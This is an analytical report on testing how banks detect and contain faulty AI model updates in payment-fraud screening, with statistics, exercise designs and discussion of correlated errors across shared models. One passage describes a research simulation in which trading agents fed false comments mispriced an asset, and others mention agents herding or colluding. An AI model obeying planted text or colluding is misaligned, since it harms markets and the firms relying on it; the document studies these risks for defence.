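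P(alarm) = 1 − Σ C(200, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>200−*k*</sup>, summed from *k* = 0 to *k* = 9,

where C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* outputs out of 200.

On a normal day reviewers find an average of four errors, and the chance of finding 10 or more, which triggers an alarm, is 0.7%. That gives a false alarm about once every four and a half months. After the update they find an average of 10 errors a day, and the chance of an alarm rises to 55%. The fault therefore goes undetected almost half the time after one day of checks, 21% of the time after two days and 9% after three.

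Northmere can improve these odds by checking more outputs or by lowering the number of errors that triggers an alarm. The last column assumes that reviewers finish their check at the end of each day.

| Outputs checked a day | Errors that trigger an alarm | False-alarm chance a day | Chance a day of catching the fault | Average extra wrong decisions before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 0.4% | 23% | 1,540 |
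| 200 | 10 | 0.7% | 55% | 660 |
| 200 | 8 | 4.9% | 79% | 460 |
| 400 | 16 | 0.8% | 85% | 420 |

A smaller fault can do more damage because it takes longer to detect. If the error rate rises only to 3%, the update adds 120 wrong decisions a day, but the original check has only an 8% chance of catching it each day. The alarm comes after 12 days on average, by which time the model has made nearly 1,500 extra wrong decisions, compared with 660 for the larger fault. Checking a week's results together helps a little. With 1,400 outputs and an alarm at 42 errors, the bank has about an even chance of catching the smaller fault each week and less than a 1% chance of a false alarm.

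The reviewers also make mistakes. If they spot only four in five of the model's wrong decisions, a 5% error rate looks like 4%, and the daily chance of an alarm falls from 55% to 28%. People who can see the model's answer tend to agree with it, so reviewers should make their own decision before they see the model's.

A fault that affects only some requests is even harder to detect. Anthropic's routing error began with 0.8% of requests. Even if all of those had produced wrong decisions at Northmere, the error rate would have risen to only 2.8%, and reviewers would have raised the alarm on about one day in 20. If 16% of requests were misrouted, about a fifth of the misrouted alerts would have to be decided wrongly to produce the three-point rise in this example.

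A more serious weakness of random checks is that they include few frauds. Only 240 of the 12,000 alerts are real frauds, so 200 random outputs contain about four. If the update makes the model release 48 frauds a day instead of 12, reviewers would see, on average, fewer than one of the 48 each day. The other 324 extra errors, in which the model refers safe payments to investigators, do much less harm but would make up just over half of the errors that reviewers find.

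Northmere can avoid this problem by mixing 100 old alerts known to be frauds into the live ones each day and discarding the model's answers to them before they can affect a payment. The healthy model misses 5% of these alerts and the faulty one 20%. If the alarm is set to go off at 12 or more misses, there is a 0.4% chance of a false alarm each day and about a 99% chance of catching the fault on the first day. The bank should draw the 100 from a large collection and keep adding recent cases, because a model that does well on last year's scams can still miss new ones.

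Counting the payments the model refers also takes almost no effort. In this example, referrals would rise from 1,000 a day to 1,288, and investigators would probably notice the extra work before any reviewer finished a sample.

If faults begin on one day in 100, about 58% of first-day alarms from the 200-output check are false, because there are so many more normal days. Northmere should therefore check another 400 outputs the same day before stopping anything. Its investigators can check 167 an hour, so this takes about two and a half hours. If the second check also finds at least 16 errors, the chance that the fault is real rises to about 99%.

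### Running the scenario

Northmere can test its reviewers without warning them and without risking any payment. The facilitator changes about 3% of the model's correct decisions to wrong ones, but only in the records that go to the reviewers, so the real decisions are unaffected. Reviewers then find about 10 errors a day instead of four, with the same random variation as in a real fault. The facilitator also alters the answers to the known frauds. Two senior managers know about the exercise and can end it.

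The seeded errors should follow a pattern, because real faults usually do. They might affect only payments to new recipients, or only alerts that arrive at night. In a harder version, the facilitator keeps the number of referrals steady so nobody can spot the fault from the daily totals.

The exercise should also hide the cause. That same week, Northmere's engineers make a harmless change to the prompt, a newspaper reports a new type of scam, and the provider's status page shows no problem. Staff then have several plausible explanations, and the most convenient is that fraudsters have got better.

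Once reviewers raise the alarm, managers learn that it is an exercise and work through the rest as a simulation. In August, the Bank of England published four steps that the AI Consortium's group on novel uses of AI had proposed for dealing with outputs that no longer match expectations. A firm identifies the type of failure, uses observable signals to detect how it shows up, establishes the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and applies controls chosen in advance to contain it. In a real incident the signals usually come first, so Northmere should work out most of this beforehand.

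In alert sorting, the main failures are releasing too many alerts, referring too many and giving answers the software cannot read. The signs are, respectively, missed known frauds, a jump in referrals and a rise in rejected answers. As minimum evidence, the bank could rerun last month's alerts with last month's prompt. If the model now does worse on them, something has changed at the provider. If it does as well as before, engineers should look for the cause in the new prompt, the bank's own software or fraudsters' behaviour. One rerun may miss a fault that comes and goes, as Anthropic's compiler bug did on identical requests. Consortium members also recommended testing an AI system both as a whole and part by part, since the models inside it can change independently.

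Containment often starts with a rollback. Northmere can return to its old prompt or an older pinned version of the model, but only the provider can reverse a change to routing or serving software. The facilitator should refuse at least one rollback request and see whether anyone thinks of buying the same model through a reseller, which would have avoided most of the trouble in August 2025.

The Consortium's steps stop at containment, so the test also has to cover repairing past decisions. Suppose the faulty version ran for 52 hours and sorted 26,000 alerts. Investigators would need six and a half days to recheck them all by hand. The bank can instead rerun the alerts through the restored model and have investigators check only those where the two results differ. That should catch most of the 780 extra wrong decisions, plus some borderline ones that would have changed anyway. Fraudulent payments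 that were released come first, since another bank may still be able to freeze the money.

To do this, Northmere needs a timestamped record of every answer, and it has to establish when the fault began. A customer who assumed that Anthropic's routing error began with the surge in complaints on 29 August would have missed the first 24 days.

The facilitator records how long the bank takes to raise the alarm, decide whether to stop the model, remove the last faulty output and finish repairing past decisions. A bank can be quick at one of these steps and slow at another. OpenAI took about three days from the start of its release to recognise the problem, then about a day to restore the old version.

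### A pass mark based on harm

Northmere's tolerance limits only delay, so it does not define when bad decisions amount to a disruption. The bank could start counting the 48 hours when the error rate exceeds some threshold, but the time limit would then be the same for a slight fault and a terrible one.

Limiting the harm directly is simpler. For example, managers could decide that a single fault may let through at most 100 more frauds than the model normally would. They could instead limit the money lost, or count vulnerable customers separately. As with the limit on waiting, they should agree the number before the exercise.

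In this example, the faulty update releases 36 extra frauds a day, or 1.5 an hour, so the bank has about 67 hours to stop it. We assume that reviewers report at the end of each day, managers take four hours to confirm an alarm and decide what to do, and a rollback takes 24 hours, as OpenAI's did.

If Northmere finds the fault on the first day by checking known frauds, the rollback finishes at hour 52, after the model has released 78 extra frauds, and the bank passes. If it checks only 200 random outputs and misses the fault that day, the rollback cannot finish before hour 76. By then the model has released 114 extra frauds, and the bank fails. Random checks alone therefore give the bank a 55% chance of passing, however well its managers respond to the alarm.

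### When stopping the model does more damage

Managers could also switch the model off as soon as they have confirmed the fault, without waiting for the rollback. If they did so at hour 28, the model would have released only 42 extra frauds. If the bank detected the fault a day late, switching the model off would limit the total to 78. With random checks alone, switching it off raises the chance of passing from 55% to 79%.

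By stopping the faulty model, the bank chooses to have an outage. While it waits 24 hours for the rollback, 12,000 alerts arrive and investigators sort 4,000. No payment waits longer than about 16 hours, provided the restored model clears the backlog promptly. Stopping is clearly right in this case, because a delay of less than a day does far less harm than dozens of frauds.

The answer changes if nobody knows when the fix will come. Anthropic deployed its first fixes about five days after complaints surged. Investigators working without a model would exceed the 48-hour tolerance on the third day, so a bank that stopped the model without a second one ready would avoid breaching its fraud tolerance but breach its delay tolerance instead. The facilitator should run the scenario twice, once with a rollback the next day and once with no news from the provider for a week.

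Managers may have better options than leaving the model fully on or turning it off. With 1,288 referrals a day, investigators have time for about 2,700 more checks. Managers could keep the model running and have investigators check the riskiest payments it would release, such as large ones to new recipients. If reviewers have found a pattern in the errors, the bank could stop using the model only for alerts that fit the pattern.

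Some members of the AI Consortium worry that a kill switch, a control that shuts a system off at once, could interrupt critical functions. In the February minutes, they gave the example of a switch that stops a faulty system but also impedes payments across the financial system. Northmere's switch could cause the same problem on a small scale if it turned off the whole screening software, because every payment would stop, including the great majority that never raise an alert. The switch should disconnect only the model and send its alerts to the fallback. If the same faulty update hit many banks and they all used their switches on the same afternoon, even well-designed switches could delay a great many payments.

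The Bank of England is considering options that include circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across a market if AI goes wrong, its deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in June (Seers, 2026). She also said that having a human approve every action by an autonomous AI agent is unlikely to be realistic.

Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks, asked 230 US banking professionals in which of four areas of AI incident response their institution was least prepared. In the resulting *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), about 34% chose kill-switch protocols and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The widely repeated 72% figure in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) is the sum of the two, so it doesn't show how many banks would be unable to stop a model.

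The survey is best read as showing that about a third of these bankers consider stopping a model their bank's weakest area. It doesn't measure what share of banks lack a kill switch, although the press release, Wolters Kluwer (2026), describes the 34% as saying that such protocols "aren't in place". Respondents had to pick a weakest area even if their bank was good at all four, and those who picked another area may have had no kill switch either. The 230 respondents were also individuals, some of whom may work for the same bank.

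A switch helps only after someone has noticed the fault. Meghji argues in *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code* that the worst case is a model making thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months, and that this would be a failure of monitoring. Wolters Kluwer's survey gives some support to this view. The largest group of respondents, 35%, chose ongoing monitoring and the detection of drift (a gradual decline in a model's performance) as the hardest AI vendor risk to manage.

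Someone must also have the authority to use the switch. Corporate Compliance Insights argues that a bank has to decide who that is before an incident, because a model can repeat an error across thousands of decisions before anyone notices the pattern. Northmere should run part of its exercise at night and let the duty manager use the real switch on a working copy of the system. The facilitator can then count how many alerts reach the fallback and how many payments unrelated to the model stop.

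## How can a test model the same error at many firms?

Northmere could pass every one of its own tests and still not know how many other banks would fail on the same day. Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance, in any quarter, of breaching their tolerance for payments. If their failures are independent, the chance that five or more breach it in the same quarter is

P(five or more) = Σ C(10, *k*) 0.01<sup>*k*</sup> 0.99<sup>10−*k*</sup>, summed from *k* = 5 to *k* = 10.

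This is about 2.4 in 100 million, or once in ten million years.

Now suppose that half of each bank's risk comes from a model that all ten use. The model fails in 0.5% of quarters and causes a breach at all ten banks when it does, so the chance of five or more breaches in a quarter is also about 0.5%, or once in 50 years. Each bank's total risk is still 1%, so a supervisor who read the ten banks' test reports separately could not tell the two cases apart.

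| Source of each bank's 1% risk | Chance a quarter that any bank breaches | Chance a quarter that five or more do |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate causes | 9.6% | 0.0000024% |
| A tenth comes from a model that all ten share | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| Half comes from a model that all ten share | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Half comes from a shared model, but only at four of the banks | 8.2% | 0.03% |

If just a tenth of the risk is common to all ten banks, a mass failure is about 40,000 times as likely as it would be if the banks failed only from separate causes.

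Sharing a model also makes the sector look safer most of the time, because failures cluster. The chance of five years without a breach is 13% if the banks fail independently and 33% if half their risk is shared. A long record without breaches is therefore weak evidence that a shared model is safe.

### Why banks would still choose the same model

Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many decision-makers on one algorithm. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in 2021 that it can leave people worse off overall, even when nothing breaks and the algorithm beats the alternative at every firm, because the firms then make the same errors. Their example was hiring. An employer that judges applicants for itself may spot a good one whom its rival overlooked, but if both use the same ranking, the second employer just gets the next name on the list. *Why Better Models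 Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) places the result at the start of a growing literature.

The same thing can happen to payments when a fraud has to pass two checks, one at the sender's bank and one at the recipient's. Suppose investigators miss 8% of frauds, independently at each bank, and a model misses only 5%. With investigators at both banks, 0.64% of frauds get through. If one bank adopts the model, 0.4% do. If both adopt it and it misses the same frauds each time, 5% get through, nearly eight times as many as with investigators, even though each bank has improved its own detection.

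Sharing a model can also help. A fraudster who tries one trick at ten banks, each with its own investigators, has a 57% chance of getting it past at least one of them. If all ten banks use the model, the chance is only 5%, but a trick that gets past it will work at every bank. Fewer tricks would succeed, but each success would cause larger losses.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

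Banks could avoid these problems by using different models, provided the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions both got wrong, since two good models will agree on right answers.

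When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 13% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On the second, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on the second. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had built them.

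This is a problem for a bank that uses one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that the grading model overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some questions are harder than others and some wrong answers are more tempting. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards, allowing for question difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative. Garg had also worked on the 2025 study, and Raghavan on the original theory.

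Two unrelated models can miss the same frauds because some frauds are harder to detect than others. Suppose each model misses 5% of frauds overall. Nine frauds in ten are of a familiar kind, and each model misses 1% of those. The rest are new scams, and each model misses 41% of them. As a result, 1.7% of frauds get past both models, almost seven times the 0.25% that multiplying 5% by 5% would suggest.

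Jo and colleagues also found that adjusting for question difficulty can hide a real monoculture. OpenAI's models no longer looked alike when analysed alone, because the method treated any question they all got wrong as hard. The similarity reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. The researchers could not tell whether the models on the second leaderboard are independent or so alike that the method cannot detect the similarity.

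A scenario test does not need to establish why many firms make the same error. If one new scam gets past ten banks in a week, the banks lose money at the same time whether their models are alike or the scam is hard to detect. The cause matters afterwards, when the banks choose a remedy, because buying a wider variety of models will not stop a scam that all of them miss.

A newer study of 38 models, Tieman and Markou's *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), found that some pairs of models fail more independently than others on ten sets of test questions. For each pair, Tieman and Markou used the other 36 models to estimate how likely models were to choose each question's wrong answers. They also gave all the models 100 unrelated open-ended prompts. To estimate how much structure two models' responses share, they measured how much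 a file-compression program could shrink the responses when it stored them together.

Shared errors averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs of models and 0.086 for the least similar, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. A bank choosing a fallback could use this method without access to the models' inner workings. Even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance, but hard questions may explain some of that excess, since the comparison uses each model's overall error rate. The relationship between model differences and shared errors was also modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after Tieman and Markou allowed for the models' abilities and for similarity of meaning.

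Forecasting results suggest even stronger links. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) put 568 yes-or-no questions about events to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some outcomes had probably leaked into the training data, so these figures need caution. To see what they would mean for a group, take *N* forecasters whose errors vary equally and have an average correlation of *ρ*. Averaging their forecasts reduces the error only as much as averaging

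*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones would. With a correlation of 0.78, ten forecasters are worth about 1.25. That is close to a result in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a survey of AI trading systems, which cites a study of a prediction market where ten models were worth about 1.4.

### Customers whom every bank turns away

A customer whom one bank wrongly blocks can normally go to another. Kim and colleagues used job applications to simulate what happens when trying another firm no longer helps. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, an applicant would have a 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3%, chance of getting no interview. When the simulated employers used 20 different language models instead, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If they had all used one model for the same job, 75% would have got none.

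Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so 20% overstates the injustice. Monoculture even helped successful applicants, because those every employer wanted could choose where to work.

The equivalent in banking might be a small charity that sends money to a war zone. Northmere's model holds the charity's payments, so the charity opens an account at a second bank, whose model holds them too. Each bank records one customer wrongly delayed and stays well within its error limits, but neither records that the charity can't pay its staff from any account.

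Banks can share errors even if they use different models to screen payments. According to Bank of England minutes, members of the AI Consortium gave the example in October 2025 of firms whose programs become very similar because they all write software with the same AI coding tool. The same flaw could then be in all of their payment software. Members added in February that AI systems with different underlying models can also fail together because of their speed, autonomy and shared vulnerabilities to attack (Bank of England minutes).

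### When AI agents trade alike

In markets, the concern is AI agents, programs that use a model to choose actions and carry them out. In June, Sarah Breeden warned that agents could cause a "market meltdown" by all reacting identically to the same signal (The Next Web, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). In November, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee added that agents might collude (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

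Agents might also herd, which means they ignore what they know and follow other traders. The best evidence on this is reassuring. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a 2009 experiment whose original participants were 32 finance professionals in London. An asset was worth either 0 or 100. Each trader could see what earlier traders had done and received a private clue that was right 70% of the time.

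Four language models replaced the professionals. The models acted on their own clue in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the set-up, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. They ignored the clue and relied on other traders' actions in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models did this, they tended to trade against the crowd.

The models shared at least one weakness with people, which was that they rarely acted sensibly on their clues when red stood for good news and green for bad. Many agents could make a mistake like that at the same time without copying anyone.

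Hansen and Lee say they did not study what happens when everyone uses the same model, and their design excludes that case because each agent's clue was drawn separately. If each clue has a 30% chance of being wrong, the chance that ten separate clues are all wrong is about 6 in a million. If all ten agents get the same clue from one model's reading of the news, the chance that they are all wrong is 30%. Agents can therefore herd less than people and still trade more alike. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), which reports an earlier experiment, found roughly this. Its AI traders priced an asset close to its true value but differed less from one another than human traders do.

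Firms will also tune their agents to make money, and herding, or following the crowd, is sometimes profitable. When Hansen and Lee told their agents when herding would be profitable, the agents herded, though not readily. Rational herding is as bad as irrational herding for the risk of extreme losses, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026).

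Ross and colleagues tested the shared-model problem more directly by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each response that corrected a gap between price and true value. The remainder was correlated across models, more strongly for more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to the correlation. Averaging the models' decisions could not reduce the variance of the remainder below 0.010, about half the single-model variance of 0.021.

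They then ran a simulated market for 100 rounds. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. Then every agent received eight comments each round, all claiming the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of random traders. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

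The experiment has weaknesses. The false comments instructed agents to trade on the lower value, so it partly measured obedience. Each simulated market contained only one kind of model, so the results can't show how much a mixture would help. The 21 pairs of models are not independent observations, because each of the seven models appears in six pairs.

Other simulations give conflicting results on whether AI traders are a danger even without false news. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), prices rose above the true value and then fell back, whether all the traders used one model or several models competed. Mixing models reduced the swings only in some cases. But in *Machine Spirits* (2026), markets where every trader used the same leading model stayed close to the true value. A tester should not take a correlation or a crash size from any one of these experiments. They are best used as a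 source of injects, and the false story is the most promising one.

The Bank of England is building its own simulations with foreign counterparts to study when trading agents would herd and make a market crisis worse, according to its April letter to Parliament. Its partners are the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 (*AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*, 2026). The Bank of England may also explore whether firms could reduce the risk by changing the goals they give their agents. By October it was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector (Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026).

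### Failures that spread in minutes and errors that spread for months

The AI Consortium's group on contagion distinguishes provider outages, which could affect many firms within minutes and would be obvious, from correlated errors. These could build up gradually and become apparent only when someone compares firms, according to the June minutes published by the Bank of England. The group concluded that testing for contagion might have to involve several firms at once. Members also favoured wargaming, in which participants explore how things could go wrong, over trying to forecast particular outcomes.

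For the fast kind of failure, a neutral body could learn a lot by asking each bank what its fallback relies on and adding up the answers. If ten banks each plan to hire 60 temporary investigators but agencies can supply only 200 in total, at most three banks could hire all the investigators they need. The same calculation applies to capacity at a second model provider, which could run out if many new customers arrived at once. A joint exercise would then start the outage at every bank at the same time and limit the staff and capacity the banks share to the real total.

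Slow errors need a different test because no bank will notice anything unusual. All the banks have to judge the same cases, and someone has to compare their answers.

### A test with the same alerts at ten banks

Suppose ten banks take part and six of them, including Northmere, use the same model. The neutral body prepares 2,000 invented alerts, half for fraudulent payments and half for legitimate ones, and keeps the correct answers to itself. Each bank runs the alerts through a copy of its real system, with its own prompts and rules, and returns one decision per alert.

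Every bank misses about 50 of the 1,000 frauds, a 5% miss rate, so none has reason to worry. The pooled answers could still vary widely, depending on why the banks missed those frauds.

| Reason for the misses | Frauds that at least five of the ten banks miss | Frauds that all six users of the model miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors, with every fraud equally hard | Almost certainly none | None |
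| Unrelated errors, with a tenth of the frauds much harder (41% missed, against 1%) | 39 | Probably none |
| The six users make identical errors | 50 | 50 |

Counting the frauds that all six users miss separates hard scams from a shared weakness much better than counting those that at least half the banks miss. The second method gives counts of 39 and 50, which are too close to tell the two causes apart. In practice the six banks' prompts differ, so the number of frauds that all six miss will lie somewhere between none and 50.

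To interpret a result in between, the body should also have investigators review the alerts by hand and run the alerts through some banks' old sorting rules. This is needed because, as Jo and colleagues' OpenAI result shows, questions can look hard only because similar models share a blind spot. If the investigators catch most of the frauds that all six users miss, the model is at fault. If they miss them too, the scams are hard, and switching models would probably achieve little.

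The honest payments need the same treatment. If one bank wrongly holds a payment, the customer is inconvenienced, but if eight banks wrongly hold payments from the same type of customer, those customers have almost no other bank to use. The body should include many unusual but legitimate customers, such as the charity, because a random sample would contain few of them.

Repeating the test each month with the same alerts could also expose a faulty update that is too slight for any one bank to notice. Language models vary from run to run, so in a normal month each bank might miss about ten frauds that it caught the month before. If an update added five more, Northmere would not be alarmed by fifteen new misses, but the neutral body would see that all six users had missed the same five frauds at once. If the normal misses were unrelated across banks, the chance that all six would newly miss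 even one fraud in common would be about one in a billion. Banks will miss the same borderline cases more often than that, so the body should first run the test for a few ordinary months to learn what is normal. It also needs a second, changing set of alerts, in case banks adjust their systems to the familiar ones.

The sector needs its own limit as well. Northmere passed its test of a faulty update because it released 78 extra frauds, below its limit of 100. If all six users had the same fault and responded equally well, they would release 468 extra frauds in just over two days, and each would pass. Whether 468 is tolerable depends on things no single bank controls, such as how quickly the banks that received the money can freeze it.

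A version for trading firms would need several rounds, because each firm's orders change the price that the others see. Every firm would connect a copy of its agents to a simulated market. The neutral body would send every copy the same prices and news, including one false story. It would then add up their orders, adjust the price and start the next round.

The body would measure how far the firms' orders fail to cancel out. If ten firms' orders each have a standard deviation of £10 million and are uncorrelated, their total has a standard deviation of about £32 million. This rises to about £74 million with a correlation of 0.5, which is close to the one Ross and colleagues measured, and to £100 million if the firms trade identically.

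### What the banks may share

Invented alerts avoid most customer privacy problems, but they limit the test because whoever invents the frauds has to guess what real fraudsters will try. Past frauds would be more realistic, but the banks would have to remove names, account numbers and anything else that could identify a victim.

The answers are also sensitive, because criminals could use a list of frauds that get past six banks. The neutral body should therefore hold the detailed results, tell each bank only about its own errors, and give the model's provider what it needs to fix the fault.

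The body can do much of the work without seeing any individual bank's answers. For each alert, every pair of banks agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its answer and the other subtracts. The random numbers cancel in the total, so the body learns how many banks released a payment but not which ones. It would need separate totals for the six users of the model and the four other banks. The method protects banks less well in small groups, because a total of four for the four other banks would show that all of them released the payment.

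Competition law bars rival banks from exchanging commercially sensitive information in ways that weaken competition. That could include what they pay a provider, which customers they intend to accept and when they plan to switch models. Banks should be particularly careful not to agree to drop a provider after a bad result. Each bank should receive its own results and the sector's total, then decide alone what to do. Lawyers should settle what banks may share before the first alert goes out, since a bank that is unsure will probably send nothing.

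Choosing a neutral body is difficult. UK regulators can require banks to provide information, so no bank could opt out, but banks may be less candid with a supervisor who can penalise them. CMORG could do this, but its members include the firms under test. A university would be more independent but could not make banks take part.

The AI Consortium's group on novel uses of AI suggested voluntary reporting of outputs. That would be quicker to set up than a compulsory scheme, but the banks with the worst results have the most reason to decline. If three out of six users didn't report, most of the pattern could be missed.

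### Does AI add anything new?

Some practitioners doubt that herding by AI is a serious danger. In October 2025, Canadian authorities and the Global Risk Institute brought together more than 50 people from finance, government and universities. Most agreed that AI could increase risks to financial stability unless firms and regulators took precautions. When asked to choose up to two main sources of that risk, 44% of respondents picked autonomous AI that influences markets and 32% picked dependence on a few suppliers.

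OSFI's *FIFAI II* records that some participants disagreed about the markets. They regarded volatility as a normal part of their business and thought existing controls and technical thresholds already made widespread herding less likely. They could also point to the trading models that Canadian institutions have developed in-house.

The second argument is good but incomplete. The studies of shared errors mostly tested general-purpose language models, so their correlations may not apply to trading models that a bank has trained on its own data for its own strategy. But a proprietary model might take in news that a common foundation model has summarised, and an error in the summary would reach every firm that used the summary. The neutral body could check for this by asking where each trading model's inputs come from.

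Thresholds work best against sudden problems. A circuit breaker, which pauses trading after a sharp price move, would give people time to discover that a story was false, but it wouldn't help a charity that ten banks have been turning away for months.

In February, some members of the AI Consortium encouraged the contagion group to consider whether AI adds any new risk to ordinary algorithmic trading. Automated traders helped to briefly wipe almost $1 trillion off the value of American shares in the Flash Crash of 2010, long before anyone traded with language models. Members also noted that AI differs from older systems in its scale and unpredictability, since the same input can produce different outputs.

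Unpredictability is a weak reason to expect extra danger, because random differences between agents tend to cancel out. Ross and colleagues averaged five responses from each model before measuring the correlations, which removed some of this randomness, so single trades would probably have been less alike. But unpredictability makes a test harder to repeat, so testers should run each scenario several times.

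A better reason to expect something new is that language models act on text. An older algorithm that follows only prices would not react to a false report until other people had traded on it, whereas an agent that reads the news could act at once. A firm can test this difference on its own by giving its existing algorithm and its AI agent the same invented story, at the same prices, and comparing their orders.

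## What have sector-wide exercises tested and found?

No authority has published a shared test of AI errors like the one imagined above for ten banks. But regulators and trade bodies have run many firms through the same scenario at once and published some of what they learned. The scenarios cover cyber attacks, a failure of the sector's infrastructure and the loss of a cloud company, but not the failure of an AI service. Several findings would still apply to an AI failure, especially those on when a firm should disconnect from a damaged system and how it can tell that it is safe to reconnect.

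### Two tests of corrupted data

The Bank of England has published findings from two such stress tests, held in 2022 and 2024. It runs them for its Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole.

*Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) describes a voluntary desktop exercise with no pass mark. The PRA invited systemically important firms and some smaller ones, and let each adapt the scenario to its own systems as long as it stayed equally severe. In the scenario, an attacker with help from an insider changed payee details at two firms at the same time to send payments to the wrong accounts. The firms confirmed the attack outside business hours.

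The 2024 test concerned wholesale services, which financial firms provide to one another. In its scenario, an attack cast doubt on the data that banks use to settle trades, the step in which securities and money change hands. *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (Mackinnon and Benjamin, 2025) reports that firms worked through a suspected attack, a confirmed attack and a longer attack. Large and specialist banks took part, and insurers and building societies played the customers. The participants supplied data, modelled the effects and discussed their responses in workshops.

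Both scenarios resemble a faulty model update, because a system can keep running while its results are wrong. The 2022 test took the disruption as given and did not examine how firms prevent or detect an attack. That was sensible for a study of response and recovery, but a test of a faulty update that did the same would skip the hardest part, which is detecting the fault. If Northmere's facilitator had begun by announcing the fault, nobody would have learned how easily random checks miss it.

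The suspected attack in the 2024 test is a better pattern to copy because firms had to make decisions while still unsure. An AI version could start with a suspected fault, then confirm it, then extend it to a week. Mackinnon and Benjamin point out that such variations show how responses change without anyone having to repeat the whole test.

Firms can also repair corrupted payment data from a clean copy. Breeden and Mackinnon expect payment systems and other shared infrastructure to supply much of the clean data, and they want firms to build and test record-comparison tools in advance. But no outside body has a record of what Northmere's model should have decided, so the bank has to rely on its own old alerts with known outcomes.

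### Which payments should go first?

The FPC wants payments completed by the end of the day they are due, which is a stricter impact tolerance than Northmere's 48 hours. On Northmere's scenario card, the model fails at 15:00 on a Friday. If investigators start four hours later and sort 200 alerts an hour, they will have sorted 1,000 of the 4,500 alerts that arrive by midnight. Any of the other 3,500 payments that were due that day will be late, even though Northmere goes on to pass its own test. 3,500 late payments at one bank would hardly threaten the financial system, but in this scenario other banks have lost the same model.

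Mackinnon and Benjamin report that participants in 2024 were good at modelling scenarios, but most lacked a mature understanding of the FPC's tolerance, so Northmere would not be unusual in overlooking it.

The FPC loosened that tolerance after the 2022 test. It now accepts that a rushed recovery can do more damage than a late one, and that a firm may be unable to restore its service until a third party recovers. A bank that has lost its model provider might want to rely on this, but it would still need to have planned, rehearsed and invested to limit the harm during the outage.

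Some participants in 2024 decided to process no transactions during the disruption. Some feared that partial processing would make the records harder to reconcile later. Others thought the FCA's rules on treating customers fairly stopped them from putting some customers ahead of others. The FCA disagreed, saying that firms should consider giving priority to the payments that best protect markets and financial stability, and that rigidly processing payments in the order they arrived is more likely to break its rules.

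This is awkward for Northmere, because its tolerance is 48 hours for both a hospital's payroll and a birthday gift, so staff have reason to take the oldest alerts first. Suppose 25 of the 500 alerts that arrive each hour concern payments whose delay would do serious harm. If investigators sort those first, none waits more than about four hours. When the model returns at hour 72, the oldest ordinary payment will have waited about 47 hours instead of 45. The bank is still within its tolerance, but its managers have little more than an hour, instead of five, to decide whether to trust the model again.

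That trade-off seems worthwhile, and a second, shorter limit for critical payments would make the choice explicit. Northmere also needs a way to recognise those payments. If it uses the same model to judge which payments are urgent, it will lose both the sorting and the ranking when that model fails.

Banks can also reduce the harm without making the payment. Breeden and Mackinnon suggest emergency cash or larger overdrafts for people whose money is late. But Northmere can extend overdrafts only to its own customers, and the hospital's nurses probably have accounts at a dozen banks. A sector-wide scheme, which Breeden and Mackinnon also favour, would reach the nurses who bank elsewhere. In the 2024 test, service providers could offer credit, but they knew too little about their customers' finances to say whether they could meet demand in a longer incident.

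### When to disconnect

Mackinnon and Benjamin discuss disconnection at length, in which a firm cuts its link to a system that may be under attack. Disconnecting can protect everyone else, but it can also disable the firm's own workarounds, because manual processing may need the same link. They want firms to find out whether a reduced connection could stay open, and they want technical and business staff to agree on the plan together.

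Northmere sends alerts to the model and receives answers, and it could stop sending the alerts or stop using the answers. If an intruder at the provider might be reading customers' data, Northmere should stop sending alerts. If only the answers are suspect, it can keep sending alerts while investigators make the decisions, so that it still collects evidence on the model's quality and can see when it improves. A single on/off switch for the whole connection would not allow this.

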